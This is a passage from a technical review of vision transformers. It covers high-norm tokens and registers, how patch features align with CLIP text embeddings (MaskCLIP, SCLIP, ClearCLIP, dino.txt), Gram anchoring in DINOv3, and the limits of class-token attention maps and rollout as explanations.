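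In DINOv2's giant model, sinks with values less than a fifth of the normal length were concentrated in the early and middle layers, and broadcast sinks in the deeper layers. The class token received the most attention in early layers, and patch tokens did in later ones. The vector a broadcast sink shares may not describe the image, since it could be much the same for every photograph. When Fesser and colleagues replaced a broadcast sink's value with that of another sink, the patch features changed much less than when they used an ordinary token's value. This suggests that much of what broadcast sinks add is common to sinks in general.

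A token with a high norm doesn't necessarily hold global information either. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026), a paper on image generators, reports that the registers with the highest norms gave a classification accuracy of only about 0.02, while some others reached about 0.9.

Varma and colleagues reject the idea that high-norm patch tokens store global meaning, and suggest that these tokens collect texture and background structure. When they deleted the five most active autoencoder features from these tokens, the model's representations changed by only 0.31%. But they used DINOv2 Small and selected the 2.37% of patch tokens with the largest norms at layer 8. Darcet and colleagues had found no high-norm tokens in a DINOv2 model of that size, so the experiment probably tested ordinary patches with slightly larger norms than the rest.

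### Which findings hold in other models

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) checked the original claims on a wider set of models, including Swin and PVT, two hierarchical designs without a class token. For the probes, they counted the 2% of tokens with the highest norms in each model as outliers, so even a model without a distinct high-norm group has outliers by this definition.

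| Claim | Where it held | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts in attention maps are high-norm tokens | DINOv2 giant | DINOv2 Large |
| High norms come with large models | DINOv2 giant, DeiT-III Huge, OpenCLIP Huge | DeiT-III Small and OpenCLIP Base also have them |
| They sit on redundant patches | DINOv2 giant, DeiT-III Medium, OpenCLIP Base | DINOv2 Small (reversed), PVT |
| They hold less local information | DINOv2 giant | Mixed in Swin and PVT |
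| They hold more global information | DINOv2 giant, DeiT-III Medium, OpenCLIP Base | PVT, and hardly any difference in DINOv2 Small |
| Registers clean the maps at no cost in accuracy | DINOv2 | No other model had a public version with registers |

Whether high-norm tokens appear in DINOv2 Large may depend on which layer is measured. Baxevanakis and colleagues found strong artifacts in its attention maps but much cleaner norms at the output. Jiang and colleagues found high-norm tokens in this model and noticed that the largest norm drops in the last layer. The tokens could therefore have high norms when the class token attends to them and lower norms at the output.

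The disagreement about model size is smaller than it looks, because Darcet and colleagues had already reported outliers in the Base versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III. They based their size threshold on DINOv2 alone.

The evidence for lost local information is less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. In DINOv2 giant, a probe correctly located 45.5% of ordinary tokens and 7.6% of outliers. In DeiT-III Medium, the figures were 7.5% and 7.1%. In OpenCLIP Base, the probe located slightly more outliers (8.2%) than ordinary tokens (6.8%), though its average distance error was larger for outliers. Ordinary tokens in these last two models contain little information about their position, so there is little for outliers to lose. The results for pixel reconstruction were clearer, since outliers produced worse reconstructions in all four non-hierarchical models tested.

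A probe identified the positions of PVT's outlier tokens with 100% accuracy. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute this to the model's convolutions, which preserve spatial structure. But PVT's final grid has only 7 × 7 tokens, and the outliers are the longest 2%, or about one token per image. If that token were always in the same corner, a probe could score 100% without using any information in it.

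The evidence that outlier tokens hold global information is clearer. On ImageNet, they gave higher accuracy than ordinary tokens in DINOv2 giant (68.3% vs. 50.0%), OpenCLIP Base (69.5% vs. 59.2%) and DeiT-III Medium (79.0% vs. 69.2%). The class token still gave the highest accuracy in every model.

### Background patches as shortcuts

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) argue in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* that high-norm tokens are only a late symptom of a wider behaviour, which they call lazy aggregation. Image-level labels don't specify where the object is, and attention lets every patch exchange information with every other. Since most patches show background, they argue, the easiest way for the model to reduce the loss is to spread the object's meaning across background patches and use those patches to summarise the image. The storage account instead treats high-norm tokens as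 the problem itself and registers as the solution.

Their diagnostic has two parts. The Patch Score is the cosine similarity between a final patch token and the class token. Point-in-Box is the percentage of images in which the highest-scoring patch lies inside the box around the image's single labelled object. Convolutional networks (ResNets) have no class token, so for these they used the average of the local features instead.

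| Training | ResNet | Vision transformer | Transformer with registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 68.4 | 42.7 | 41.5 |
| DINO | 71.1 | 45.3 | – |
| OpenCLIP | 53.9 | 39.8 | 37.6 |

Registers removed the high norms but didn't raise the Point-in-Box score, and DINO scores poorly although it has no high-norm tokens. This is good evidence that high norms don't cause the mismatch that Point-in-Box measures. The timing is also consistent with this, since the score of a supervised Base model stayed between about 42% and 44% throughout training, whereas high-norm tokens appeared in DINOv2 only a third of the way through training.

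A low Point-in-Box score doesn't show that the class token collected its information from the background. DINO's attention maps are known for picking out objects, yet the patch most similar to its class token is usually outside the object's bounding box. Background patches might resemble the class token because they attend to it, or because both receive the same information from the object.

Shi and colleagues also masked parts of the input image. Removing up to 70% of the patches, starting with the highest Patch Scores, didn't reduce accuracy and sometimes raised it slightly. Removing 70% starting with the lowest scores reduced accuracy by up to 60 points. So classification doesn't depend on the pixels in the high-scoring patches, and any information their tokens hold about the object came from other patches. But when these patches are missing from the input, the model can store global information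 in the remaining tokens. Testing whether the intact model uses the background tokens would require removing them late in the network, after the information had spread.

To test the causes, Shi and colleagues changed the architecture. Limiting attention to small windows in every layer of a Small model raised Point-in-Box from 50.1% to 59.8% but lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%. This supports a role for global attention. Their test of coarse supervision is weaker because it left the supervision unchanged. Instead, they enlarged the patches from 16 to 28 pixels, which reduced the share of background tokens by about 10%. Point-in-Box rose from 44% to 52%, and accuracy fell from 62% to 55%. With fewer background tokens, even a random patch is more likely to lie in the box, so chance may explain part of the gain.

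### Selective pooling into the class token

Shi and colleagues' remedy, LaSt-ViT, replaces the usual class token with a selective average of the final patch tokens. For each patch token $x_i$, it applies a Fourier transform along the token's entries, damps the high frequencies, and transforms back to get a smoothed version $\hat{x}_i$. Every entry $j$ then gets a stability score,

$$S_{i,j} = \frac{\hat{x}_{i,j}}{|\hat{x}_{i,j} - x_{i,j}| + \varepsilon}$$

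where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For each entry separately, the method picks the $K$ patches with the highest scores and averages their original values. Suppose three patches have the values 2, 1 and 3 in some entry, and smoothing turns them into 1.9, 0.9 and 1. Their scores are about 19, 9 and 0.5. With $K=2$, the image embedding gets the average of 2 and 1, which is 1.5, and the third patch contributes nothing to this entry.

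The idea is that object patches vary more smoothly along their entries than background patches. This is an odd property to rely on, because the order of entries in a transformer is arbitrary. That order can become meaningful only because the model trains with the score in place. Large positive values of $\hat{x}_{i,j}$ also raise the score, so it doesn't measure stability alone.

The results are strong. Point-in-Box rose to 55.1% with supervised training, 69.7% with DINO and 50.1% with CLIP, and the high-norm tokens disappeared. But the comparison of pooling methods for a CLIP-type Base model suggests a less specific explanation for the success. Segmentation here means matching patch tokens to the names of the classes:

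| Pooling | ImageNet accuracy | VOC segmentation, mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | 55.8 | 10.7 |
| Largest value in each entry | 53.1 | 71.9 |
| LaSt-ViT, $K=1$ | 53.5 | 72.7 |
| LaSt-ViT, $K=98$ | 56.2 | 75.9 |
| LaSt-ViT, $K=196$ (all patches) | 55.3 | 13.5 |

Taking the largest value in each entry, without the stability score, gives 61 of the 65 points gained in segmentation. The score adds the last 4 points and about 3 points of ImageNet accuracy. Averaging all the patches gives almost no improvement, so building the embedding from final patch features isn't enough without selecting among them.

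This supports part of Shi and colleagues' account. How a model forms its summary during training strongly affects where object information ends up, and a model can reach good accuracy without spreading that information over the background. But LaSt-ViT keeps both supposed causes of lazy aggregation, image-level supervision and global attention. Its success is therefore compatible with lazy aggregation but doesn't show that these two conditions cause it.

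Lazy aggregation is about why training leads to high-norm tokens, so it also doesn't compete directly with register neurons, which explain how a trained network produces them. DINOv2 is hard to reconcile with a simple version of lazy aggregation, because its giant model has high-norm tokens even though its patch loss provides finer supervision than a label.

### What "bottleneck" describes

The class token is a bottleneck in the output when users take only its final value. In a Base model, they get 768 numbers and lose anything the network represents only elsewhere. This bottleneck comes from the users' choice of what to read, and they can widen it by also taking the average of the patch tokens.

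Inside the network, patch tokens also store global information. *Thicker and Quicker* (2025), a paper on enlarging the class token, states that one class token among 197 tokens provides only 1/197 of the model's capacity for global information, but networks aren't limited to that share. Even in DINOv2 Small, which has no distinct high-norm tokens, Baxevanakis and colleagues could correctly classify 55.6% of ImageNet images from one ordinary patch token, compared with 74.8% from the class token.

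They also trained classifiers on different combinations of tokens from DINOv2 models with registers. In the large model, accuracy was 86.62% with the class token and the patch average, and 86.58% with the registers and the patch average. Leaving out the class token made almost no difference there, but it lowered accuracy by 1.6 points in the base model. Adding the registers to the class token and the patch average didn't help in the small and base models and gained only 0.12 points in the large one. For this task, the tokens largely hold the same information.

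We don't yet know whether the network depends on the copies of global information outside the class token. OpenCLIP Base evidently doesn't need them for zero-shot classification, because replacing them with a constant didn't hurt performance. The same test would be more informative in DINOv2's giant model, where Lappe and Giese found the strongest reliance on registers.

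## Can patch features be compared directly with the image embedding?

Raw patch features usually can't be compared directly with the image embedding. CLIP learns to match captions with the class token, and its final patch tokens match the same text vectors poorly. In the Base model, they average 12.6 mIoU over five segmentation datasets. Changing only the last layer, without retraining, roughly triples that score, so the network contains the local information, but the final patch tokens hold it in the wrong form for this comparison. Making patches more similar to the class token doesn't solve the problem either. In DINOv3, that similarity rose while the local features got worse.

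### Scoring patches against a text vector

CLIP's text encoder turns a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" into a vector that should lie close to the embeddings of dog photographs. Open-vocabulary segmentation applies this to single patches. The user lists some class names, and each patch gets the label whose text vector $t_c$ has the highest cosine similarity with its final token $x_i$:

$$\hat{y}_i = \arg\max_c \cos(x_i, t_c)$$

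The method needs no labelled pixels, and the list can contain any word. An image embedding can replace the text vector, for instance to find the part of a photograph that matches another photograph. Lappe and Giese connect such comparisons to the patch integration assumption.

Suppose a photograph has three patches: a dog's head, a cushion and the arm of a sofa. Labelling them requires at least two words to choose between, so let the text vector for "dog" be (1, 0) and the one for "sofa" be (0, 1). The last three columns show what happens if the network adds (10, 0) to every patch vector.

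| Patch | Vector | Dog | Sofa | With (10, 0) added | Dog | Sofa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | (4, 3) | 0.80 | 0.60 | (14, 3) | 0.98 | 0.21 |
| Cushion | (3, 4) | 0.60 | 0.80 | (13, 4) | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| Sofa arm | (0, 5) | 0.00 | 1.00 | (10, 5) | 0.89 | 0.45 |

At first all three labels are right. After the addition, every patch is labelled "dog", so the segmentation is useless, even though the differences between the patch vectors are unchanged. The average similarity to "dog" has doubled, from 0.47 to 0.94. The head patch still scores highest for "dog", so a heat map for that word alone could look fine if its colours covered only the range from 0.89 to 0.98.

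### What CLIP's training leaves open

In the last block, the same weights process the class token and the patch tokens, but the ingredients differ. Write $W$ for the output matrix. After attention the two kinds of token are

$$x_{\text{cls}} = z_{\text{cls}} + W\sum_j a_{\text{cls},j}\, v_j, \qquad x_i = z_i + W\sum_j a_{i,j}\, v_j$$

A patch has its own skip term $z_i$ and its own attention weights. CLIP's loss acts only on the class token, a limitation that *LeVLJEPA* (2026), a paper on training image and text encoders, also points out. The loss therefore doesn't require $x_i$ to point towards the right word.

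The value vectors are a better candidate. Because $W$ is linear, the match between a text vector $t$ and the class token's attention update splits into one score per token:

$$t \cdot W\sum_j a_{\text{cls},j}\, v_j = \sum_j a_{\text{cls},j}\,(t \cdot W v_j)$$

When training raises the left side for the correct caption, it must raise some of the terms on the right. Those terms may belong to the wrong patches, as Shi and colleagues' work on background shortcuts suggests, but the loss has still acted on $W v_j$.

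### MaskCLIP, SCLIP and NACLIP

In *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP*, Zhou, Loy and Dai (2021) built MaskCLIP by discarding the queries and keys in CLIP's last layer, so that each patch kept its own value vector instead of mixing in those of other patches. With CLIP Base, this raised mIoU from 9.0 to 21.7 on Pascal Context and from 4.3 to 12.5 on COCO-Stuff, which labels materials such as grass and clouds as well as objects. They attribute the weak baseline to the queries, because CLIP's training uses only the global query in the last layer.

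Wang, Mei and Yuille (2023) developed the next method, *SCLIP*, after examining CLIP's mistakes. CLIP often named the right objects but put them in the wrong places. In a photograph of a flamingo, it labelled the bird as water and the water as flamingo. *SCLIP* also found that the last layer's attention maps looked much alike for different patches. Two patches with identical attention weights get identical attention updates, whatever the patches show.

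SCLIP compares queries with queries and keys with keys, which favours patches with similar content:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QQ^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) + \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{KK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $Q$ and $K$ hold one query or key per row, and $d$ is their length. Average mIoU over eight benchmarks rose from 14.1 to 38.2, against 30.3 for MaskCLIP. (Scores from different papers need care. On COCO-Stuff, the SCLIP paper gives MaskCLIP 16.7, well above the original 12.5, probably because the evaluation procedures differ.)

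A patch doesn't necessarily match itself best under this scheme. A key of (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 with itself and 5 with an outlier at (5, 0). Hajimiri, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2024), in *Pay Attention to Your Neighbours*, raise this objection and add a bonus for nearby patches. Their method, NACLIP, increases the attention score between positions $p$ and $p'$ by

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert p-p'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

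before the softmax. The bonus is 1 for the patch itself and fades with distance, so it multiplies a weight by at most $e \approx 2.7$ before normalisation. Hajimiri and colleagues also tried the bonus alone, with no comparison of image content. Every image then gets the same attention pattern, a fixed blur of neighbouring value vectors, and even this did much better than unmodified CLIP. For this task, CLIP's own attention between patches in the last layer is worse than a blur.

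### Removing the last skip connection

These three methods all change the attention weights. In *ClearCLIP*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked whether the skip term also hurt segmentation. They segmented COCO-Stuff using the attention update, the skip term and their sum from the last layer of CLIP Base. The sum scored 4.4 mIoU, the attention update alone 11.6 and the skip term alone 0.01.

A score of 0.01 is far worse than that of random labels, which would score about 0.3 if the dataset's 171 classes were equally common. But giving every patch in the dataset the same label would score 0.01 if that class covered 1.7% of the pixels. The skip term therefore seems to push nearly all patches towards the same few words, like the constant in the dog example, more than it adds noise, which is how Lan and colleagues describe its effect.

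Their activation measurements fit this reading. In CLIP, the largest entries of the skip term grow with depth to nearly 90 times their early size, and they occur in the same few dimensions for most patches. In DINO, the largest entries typically stay below 10 at every depth. Lan and colleagues argue that shared peaks make patches hard to tell apart by cosine similarity. The more direct problem for choosing labels is that a shared vector $s$ adds $s \cdot t_c$ to the dot product for class $c$ at every patch, which biases all patches towards the same classes. Subtracting only the average skip term from each patch would show how much of the damage comes from the shared part.

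ClearCLIP removes the last layer's skip connection and MLP, and compares queries with queries. Average mIoU over five datasets separates the effect of the attention from that of the two removals:

| CLIP Base | Ordinary attention | Query–query attention |
|---|---|---|
| Skip connection and MLP kept | 12.6 | 27.3 |
| Both removed | 27.6 | 37.5 |

Each repair alone adds about 15 points, and together they add 25, so they partly fix the same problem. With query–query attention, removing only the skip connection raised the average to 33.7, while removing only the MLP lowered it slightly, to 25.9. The MLP seems to hurt results only when it no longer receives its usual input.

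The skip term matters more in the Large model, where it is much longer:

| Method | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 12.6 | 5.4 |
| MaskCLIP | 28.0 | 13.7 |
| SCLIP | 35.2 | 23.6 |
| ClearCLIP | 37.5 | 34.5 |

ClearCLIP's lead over SCLIP is 11 points in the Large model but small in the Base model, where it nearly disappears against SCLIP's published score of 37.1, which relied on renaming some classes. Part of SCLIP's success may come from a skip term that is weaker relative to the attention update. SCLIP's two softmaxes sum to 2 instead of 1, which roughly doubles the attention update, and Lan and colleagues found that just multiplying this update by a larger number improved segmentation.

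They conclude that the skip features $z_i$ contain less local information, but the test supports only the narrower claim that $z_i$ is not aligned with the text. The value vector $v_i$ is a linear map of the normalised $z_i$. MaskCLIP lets a patch draw on no other patch in the last layer and still segments far better than CLIP, so the local information must already be in $z_i$.

### Newer repairs

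MaskCLIP's value path remains a common reference point, according to *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026), but other methods now outperform ClearCLIP. *TraceCLIP* (2026) starts from what each patch contributes to the class token, much like the terms in Gandelsman and colleagues' decomposition. With CLIP Base, final patch tokens averaged 11.9 mIoU over five datasets, while contributions from the third-last, second-last and last layers averaged 16.5, 20.4 and 25.6. So even a patch's contribution at the third-last layer matches text better, on average, than its final token. The full method reaches 39.8, 1.6 points above the best earlier training-free method in the paper's comparison. With the Large model, the margin is 4.5 points.

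*OV-Stitcher* (2026), which also uses CLIP's value features without training, reports 28.0 on ADE20K with OpenCLIP Base. ClearCLIP scored 16.7 on that dataset with the original CLIP, though the different backbone and procedure may explain some of the gap. *OV-Stitcher* warns that a CLIP variant with higher zero-shot accuracy doesn't always segment better. The effect is small in its example, where MetaCLIP classifies better than OpenCLIP (72.1% against 70.2%) but segments worse on one dataset out of six, by 0.2 points.

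*RADSeg* (2025) describes an exception to the rule that patch features don't match image embeddings. It uses RADIO, a model trained to imitate several others, including SigLIP, a relative of CLIP. One small network converts RADIO's class token into SigLIP's, and another converts its patch tokens into SigLIP's patch tokens. The converted patch tokens match text poorly, because SigLIP's own patch tokens do. But RADIO's patch tokens do match text when they are passed through the class-token network, even though that network was trained only on class tokens. RADIO's two kinds of token must therefore be similar enough for one network to convert both. The resulting segmentation still needed refinement.

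The other option is to retrain the model. *TIPSv2* (2026) still lists patch-text alignment as a weakness of current image-text models. It reports that a student model trained to imitate a teacher patch by patch aligned patches with text much better than the teacher did.

### Aligning text with DINO features

DINO models have no text encoder, and DINOv2's losses never compare a class token with a patch token. DINOv3 uses 256,000 learned categories in its class-token loss and 96,000 in its patch loss. In a large DINOv2-type model, Marouani and colleagues found dimensions where patches had large values and the class token was close to zero. The LayerNorm before attention separates the two kinds of token, so the cosine similarity between them also depends on where in the network it is measured. In the giant model, the patch-only output and the full output have low CKA, which suggests that even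 a rotation would not align the two outputs.

Jose, Moutakanni and colleagues (2024), in *DINOv2 Meets Text*, solve this by training a text encoder for both kinds of token at once. Their method, dino.txt, keeps DINOv2 frozen and joins the class token $c$ to the average of the patch tokens $f_i$, giving an image vector twice the usual length. The text vector has the same length, so it splits into halves $t_{\text{cls}}$ and $t_{\text{patch}}$. Before the division by the vectors' lengths, the score that the loss compares between captions is

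$$c \cdot t_{\text{cls}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \cdot t_{\text{patch}}$$

Every patch now contributes to the training score through its final token. The method classifies an image by comparing the whole vectors. It segments an image by comparing each patch with $t_{\text{patch}}$ alone, without changing the last layer.

Jose and colleagues tested which image vector works best, using DINOv2 Large:

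| Image vector in training | ImageNet, zero-shot | COCO retrieval | ADE20K, mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 78.8 | 30.2 | 8.3 |
| Patch average | 74.7 | 32.7 | 13.3 |
| Patch maximum | 70.2 | 25.7 | 18.0 |
| Class token and maximum | 78.2 | 31.9 | 16.8 |
| Class token and average | 79.2 | 34.7 | 18.2 |

Using patches alone lowers classification accuracy by at least 4 points, and using the class token alone gives poor segmentation even with MaskCLIP's value path. Combining them gives the best results on all three tasks. Adding the class token improves segmentation from 13.3 to 18.2, but the reason is less obvious. The image encoder was frozen and had no extra layers at this stage, so the patch vectors were the same in both cases and only the text encoder had changed. Perhaps $t_{\text{cls}}$ represents what a caption says about the scene as a whole, so $t_{\text{patch}}$ doesn't have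 to and can match particular things.

Two trainable transformer blocks on top of DINOv2, a larger text encoder and better-balanced data raised the score on ADE20K to 20.6. When Jose and colleagues supplied the true object outlines, in a version of the method that also scanned the image at high resolution, the score was only 38.9. Much of the remaining error therefore lies in matching patches to words. In a bathroom photograph, for instance, the model labelled a wall "shower", evidently because the patch had taken on information from its surroundings.

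*DINOv3* uses the same recipe, with the class token and averaged patches together. *T-REN* (2026) trains tokens for whole regions to match text, instead of relying on individual patches. It improves on the *DINOv3* version by 5.9 mIoU on ADE20K and 15.8 on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes.

### Rising similarity and Gram anchoring

Poor alignment with the class token is one danger, but patch tokens can also become too similar to it. In DINOv3's long training runs, segmentation declined as the similarity between class and patch tokens rose. Maps of the similarity between one patch and all the others were smooth and well localised after 200,000 steps, but by 600,000 many irrelevant patches had become similar to the chosen one.

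Adding the same vector to every patch can make the patches more similar both to each other and to the class token. Suppose two patches are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the class token points along (0, 0, 1). The cosine between any two of these vectors is 0. If training adds (0, 0, 3) to each patch, the cosine between the patches rises to 0.90, and each patch's cosine with the class token rises to 0.95. The local content is still in the first two entries, and a linear probe could ignore the third. The real models also lost some local content that a linear probe could use, because their linear-probe segmentation scores fell.

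The remedy in *DINOv3*, Gram anchoring, acts on the similarities between patches. It takes an early checkpoint of the model, from before the decline, as a "Gram teacher". Let $X_S$ hold the current model's patch vectors for an image, one per row and scaled to length 1, and let $X_G$ hold the teacher's. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \lVert X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top \rVert_F^2$$

Each matrix contains the cosine between every pair of patches, and the loss sums the squared differences between the two matrices. In the two-patch example, the teacher's cosine is 0 and the student's is 0.90. The pair appears twice in each matrix, so the loss is 2 × 0.90² = 1.62.

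For efficiency, this loss was added only after a million training steps, when the model's local features had already deteriorated. Performance on dense tasks improved within 10,000 steps. In the best version, the teacher processes the image at twice the resolution, and its feature map is shrunk to the student's size, which smooths out irregular patches.

| Gram teacher | ImageNet | ADE20K, mIoU | Depth error (lower is better) |
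|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 50.3 | 0.307 |
| From step 200,000 | 88.0 | 53.6 | 0.285 |
| From step 200,000, double resolution | 88.0 | 55.7 | 0.281 |
| From step 100,000, double resolution | 87.9 | 55.7 | 0.284 |

Segmentation improved by 5.4 points, while classification fell by 0.2. Using a teacher from step 1,000,000 was harmful, as expected if its patch similarities had already deteriorated. Because this is an intervention, it gives much better evidence than the training curves that the relations between patches matter for dense tasks. It doesn't show that the rising similarity to the class token caused the decline, because the loss doesn't include the class token.

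Gram anchoring doesn't make patches comparable with the image embedding either, because its loss depends only on the cosines between patches. Applying the same rotation to every patch vector would leave those cosines and the loss unchanged, but could completely change the angles between the patches and the class token. DINOv3 therefore still needs the separate text training.

Gram anchoring also doesn't preserve every kind of local information. Weng and colleagues tested a version of it with a DINO checkpoint as the reference. In a Base model, it substantially improved correspondence between different views of an image, but had small and mixed effects on how well a probe could recover colours and textures. In a Large model, it helped the probe in the deep layers but didn't consistently improve correspondence. The loss compares patches only within one view, so it can be low even if the same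 spot gets a different vector in another crop.

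## What does the class token's attention map show, and what can be used instead?

The last layer's attention map shows how the class token divided its attention among the patches. It often marks the main object well, especially in small self-supervised models, but it doesn't show how much each patch contributed to the image embedding. Other methods recover more of that contribution, but each makes its own assumptions. The usual tests for comparing these methods can give a good score to a map that explains nothing. To explain a particular image, it is safer to measure what the last layer added, trace the rest through earlier layers, and check the result by swapping patches.

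### The weights in one layer

Researchers read the class token's attention map largely because of the DINO paper, where Caron (2021) reported that object boundaries are directly accessible in the last block's attention. The map leaves out the class token's attention to itself and to any registers.

Researchers combine the attention heads in different ways. *$A^2$* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026) takes the mean across heads, while *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) takes the largest value at each patch. If a dog's ear gets a weight of 0.6 in one head and 0 in the other, and its paw gets 0.35 in both, the paw ranks higher under the mean (0.35 against 0.30) but lower under the maximum (0.35 against 0.6).

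Neither version includes the value vectors. Let $w$ be the direction that a classifier uses for "dog", $W$ the output matrix, and $v_i$ the value of patch $i$. Leaving aside the MLP and the final LayerNorm, patch $i$ changes the dog score in this layer by $a_i\,(w \cdot W v_i)$. In an invented photograph with three patches, this could give:

| Patch | Attention weight | Effect on "dog" per unit of attention | Contribution |
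|---|---|---|---|
| Cushion | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Dog's head | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Sofa arm | 0.2 | −2 | −0.4 |

The map is brightest on the cushion, but nearly all the support for "dog" comes from the head, and the sofa arm counts against "dog". Attention weights are never negative, so a map can't show evidence against a class. The map is also the same for every class. Switching to "sofa" would change $w$ and the last two columns, but not the attention weights.

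Dropping the registers from the map also hides the total share of attention that goes to patches. In the giant DINOv2 model with registers, Rammohan and colleagues found that the class token's last-layer attention on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, went 55% to registers and 40% to patches. Rescaling the patch weights to fill the colour range makes the map look the same whether the patches received 40% of the attention or 4%.

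The map also leaves out the skip connection and every earlier layer. Sometimes it covers only part of what the classifier reads. For example, Dallain and colleagues use the classifier published with DINO, which joins the class tokens from the last four layers, so the last layer's map covers only one of the classifier's four inputs.

A patch token in a late layer contains information from other patches as well as its own. Walmer et al. found heads in which each token attends to a neighbour in a fixed direction, under every kind of supervision they compared. A few such heads in successive layers could move information several patches to one side. A bright square on the map marks the position of a token that the class token attended to, but the information in that token may have come from elsewhere in the image. A map can therefore be clean and show the weights correctly but still be a poor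 explanation, as in Lappe and Giese's example with a cosine near zero.

### Smaller models mark objects better

Rammohan and colleagues measured how well last-layer maps mark objects. They used the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and 5,794 images from Waterbirds, which places birds against land or water backgrounds, both with boxes around the objects. For each image, they averaged the heads and computed the percentage of the class token's patch attention inside the boxes. These are the results for the smallest and largest model in each family:

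| Family | Sizes | Waterbirds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | Small → Base | 68.9 → 64.9 | 68.1 → 65.9 |
| DINOv2 with registers | Small → Giant | 82.0 → 60.8 | 74.5 → 67.6 |
| DINOv3 | Small → 7B | 76.7 → 57.7 | 72.3 → 64.9 |
| iBOT | Small → Large | 69.6 → 55.7 | 67.5 → 58.3 |
| MAE | Base → Huge | 47.4 → 37.7 | 55.1 → 50.3 |
| OpenCLIP | Base → g (1 billion) | 48.0 → 52.2 | 52.5 → 55.6 |

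In all five self-supervised families, the smallest model does better than the largest, though scores don't always fall steadily with size. In DINOv3, the Base model does best on ImageNet, at 74.0%. Small models can still do poorly. The supervised DeiT Small puts only 39.4% of its attention inside the Waterbirds boxes, compared with 68.9% for a DINO model with the same architecture, patch size and training images.

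Image-text models show no consistent trend, and their training data makes a large difference. The Large OpenCLIP model had its highest weight inside the box in 81.5% of Waterbirds images, compared with 17.2% for OpenAI's CLIP model, which has the same architecture and objective.

Averaging over heads might blur the maps of large models, since the giant DINOv2 has 24 heads and the small one has 6. Rammohan and colleagues tried the maximum over heads, a weighted average, and an average over only the most concentrated heads. The maps became more concentrated, but classifiers that relied on them didn't improve, because the attention had focused on things other than the main object.

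The decline happens late in the network. With registers, the small and base DINOv2 models mark objects best in their last block, while the large model peaks at block 21 of 24 and the giant at block 32 of 40. Between those peaks and the last block, the two larger models lose 12–13 points on Waterbirds and 4–6 on ImageNet. In the giant model, the registers' share of attention rises from 41% to 55% over the same blocks.

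The study is consistent with decoupling but doesn't establish it. The score is the percentage of patch attention that falls inside the box, so it wouldn't change if attention moved to registers and every patch weight shrank by the same factor. The drop must therefore come from the remaining patch attention moving off the object. This could happen because the class token already contains enough information about the object, or because background tokens have picked up information about the object by then, as in Shi and colleagues' account.

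In two DINOv2 models, whether the attention map marks the object is separate from whether it agrees with the embedding. In the base model without registers, attention moves off the object in the later blocks, yet Lappe and Giese found no disconnect between the model's patch-only and full outputs. In the giant model with registers, the highest attention weight falls inside the Waterbirds bounding box 82% of the time, but the patch-only output matches the full attention output poorly. Connecting the two findings would require blocking attention to the registers in the giant model's last blocks and checking whether patch attention returned to the object.

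Attention maps can still help find objects. Rammohan and colleagues cropped images around the peaks of their attention maps, enlarged the crops, embedded them with the giant DINOv2 model and trained a classifier on the embeddings. The figures below are each classifier's accuracy on the group of images where it did worst, for Waterbirds and for Spawrious, a dataset with misleading backgrounds.

| Source of the crops | Spawrious | Waterbirds |
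|---|---|---|
| No crops, full image | 77.7 | 92.8 |
| Random positions | 25.9 | 47.4 |
| Centre of the image | 43.5 | 86.3 |
| Giant model's last-layer attention | 73.8 | 89.9 |
| Small model's last-layer attention | 79.9 | 94.4 |

The best crops for the giant model come from a different network's attention, so they can't explain how the giant model builds its own embedding. They work because they contain the object. Dallain and colleagues found that the regions DINO attends to most are enough to preserve most of its classification accuracy. This also shows only that the map is a good guide to informative regions, not that the last layer took the information from there.

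Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, argue that the class token's attention maps contain spurious activations because the token's task is to summarise the whole image. They look for objects in the similarities between patches instead.

### Attention rollout

Attention rollout is the simplest attempt to include all the layers. It treats attention as a flow between tokens and multiplies the layers' attention matrices together. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, give the rule as

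$$R_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_\ell + I)\,R_{\ell-1}, \qquad R_0 = I$$

where $A_\ell$ is the attention matrix of layer $\ell$, averaged over heads, and the identity matrix $I$ stands for the skip connection. The class token's row of the final matrix is the map. Rollout follows information that moved between patches before the class token read it, which a single layer's map can't do.

The factor of one half is a strong assumption because it gives the skip connection and the attention update equal weight in every layer of every model. If we ignore the class token's attention to itself, half of any rollout map comes through the last layer's attention, a quarter through the layer before, an eighth through the one before that, and so on.

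In the invented four-block model from earlier, the third block contributed 62.5% of the dog score and the fourth 12.5%, but rollout would assign them 25% and 50%. The error would be larger in the giant DINOv2 model without registers, where the class token is almost in its final form before the last layer. Like a single attention map, rollout also leaves out the value vectors, the MLPs and which class is being scored.

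### Gradients and relevance

Gradients can account for the value vectors, which the attention map leaves out. The gradient of the dog score with respect to an attention weight measures how much the score would rise if that weight rose slightly. In the cushion example, the gradients equal the column of effects (0.2, 4 and −2), so multiplying each weight by its gradient gives the contributions. These depend on the class and can be negative, although many methods keep only the positive values.

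*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes two methods of this type. Grad-SAM weights attention maps by class gradients, and Gradient Attention Rollout builds the gradients into rollout so that the result covers all layers. Because the later steps in a real network aren't linear, a gradient only describes the effect of small changes. It also measures the effect of changing one attention weight while the others stay fixed, but the softmax makes the others shrink when one grows.

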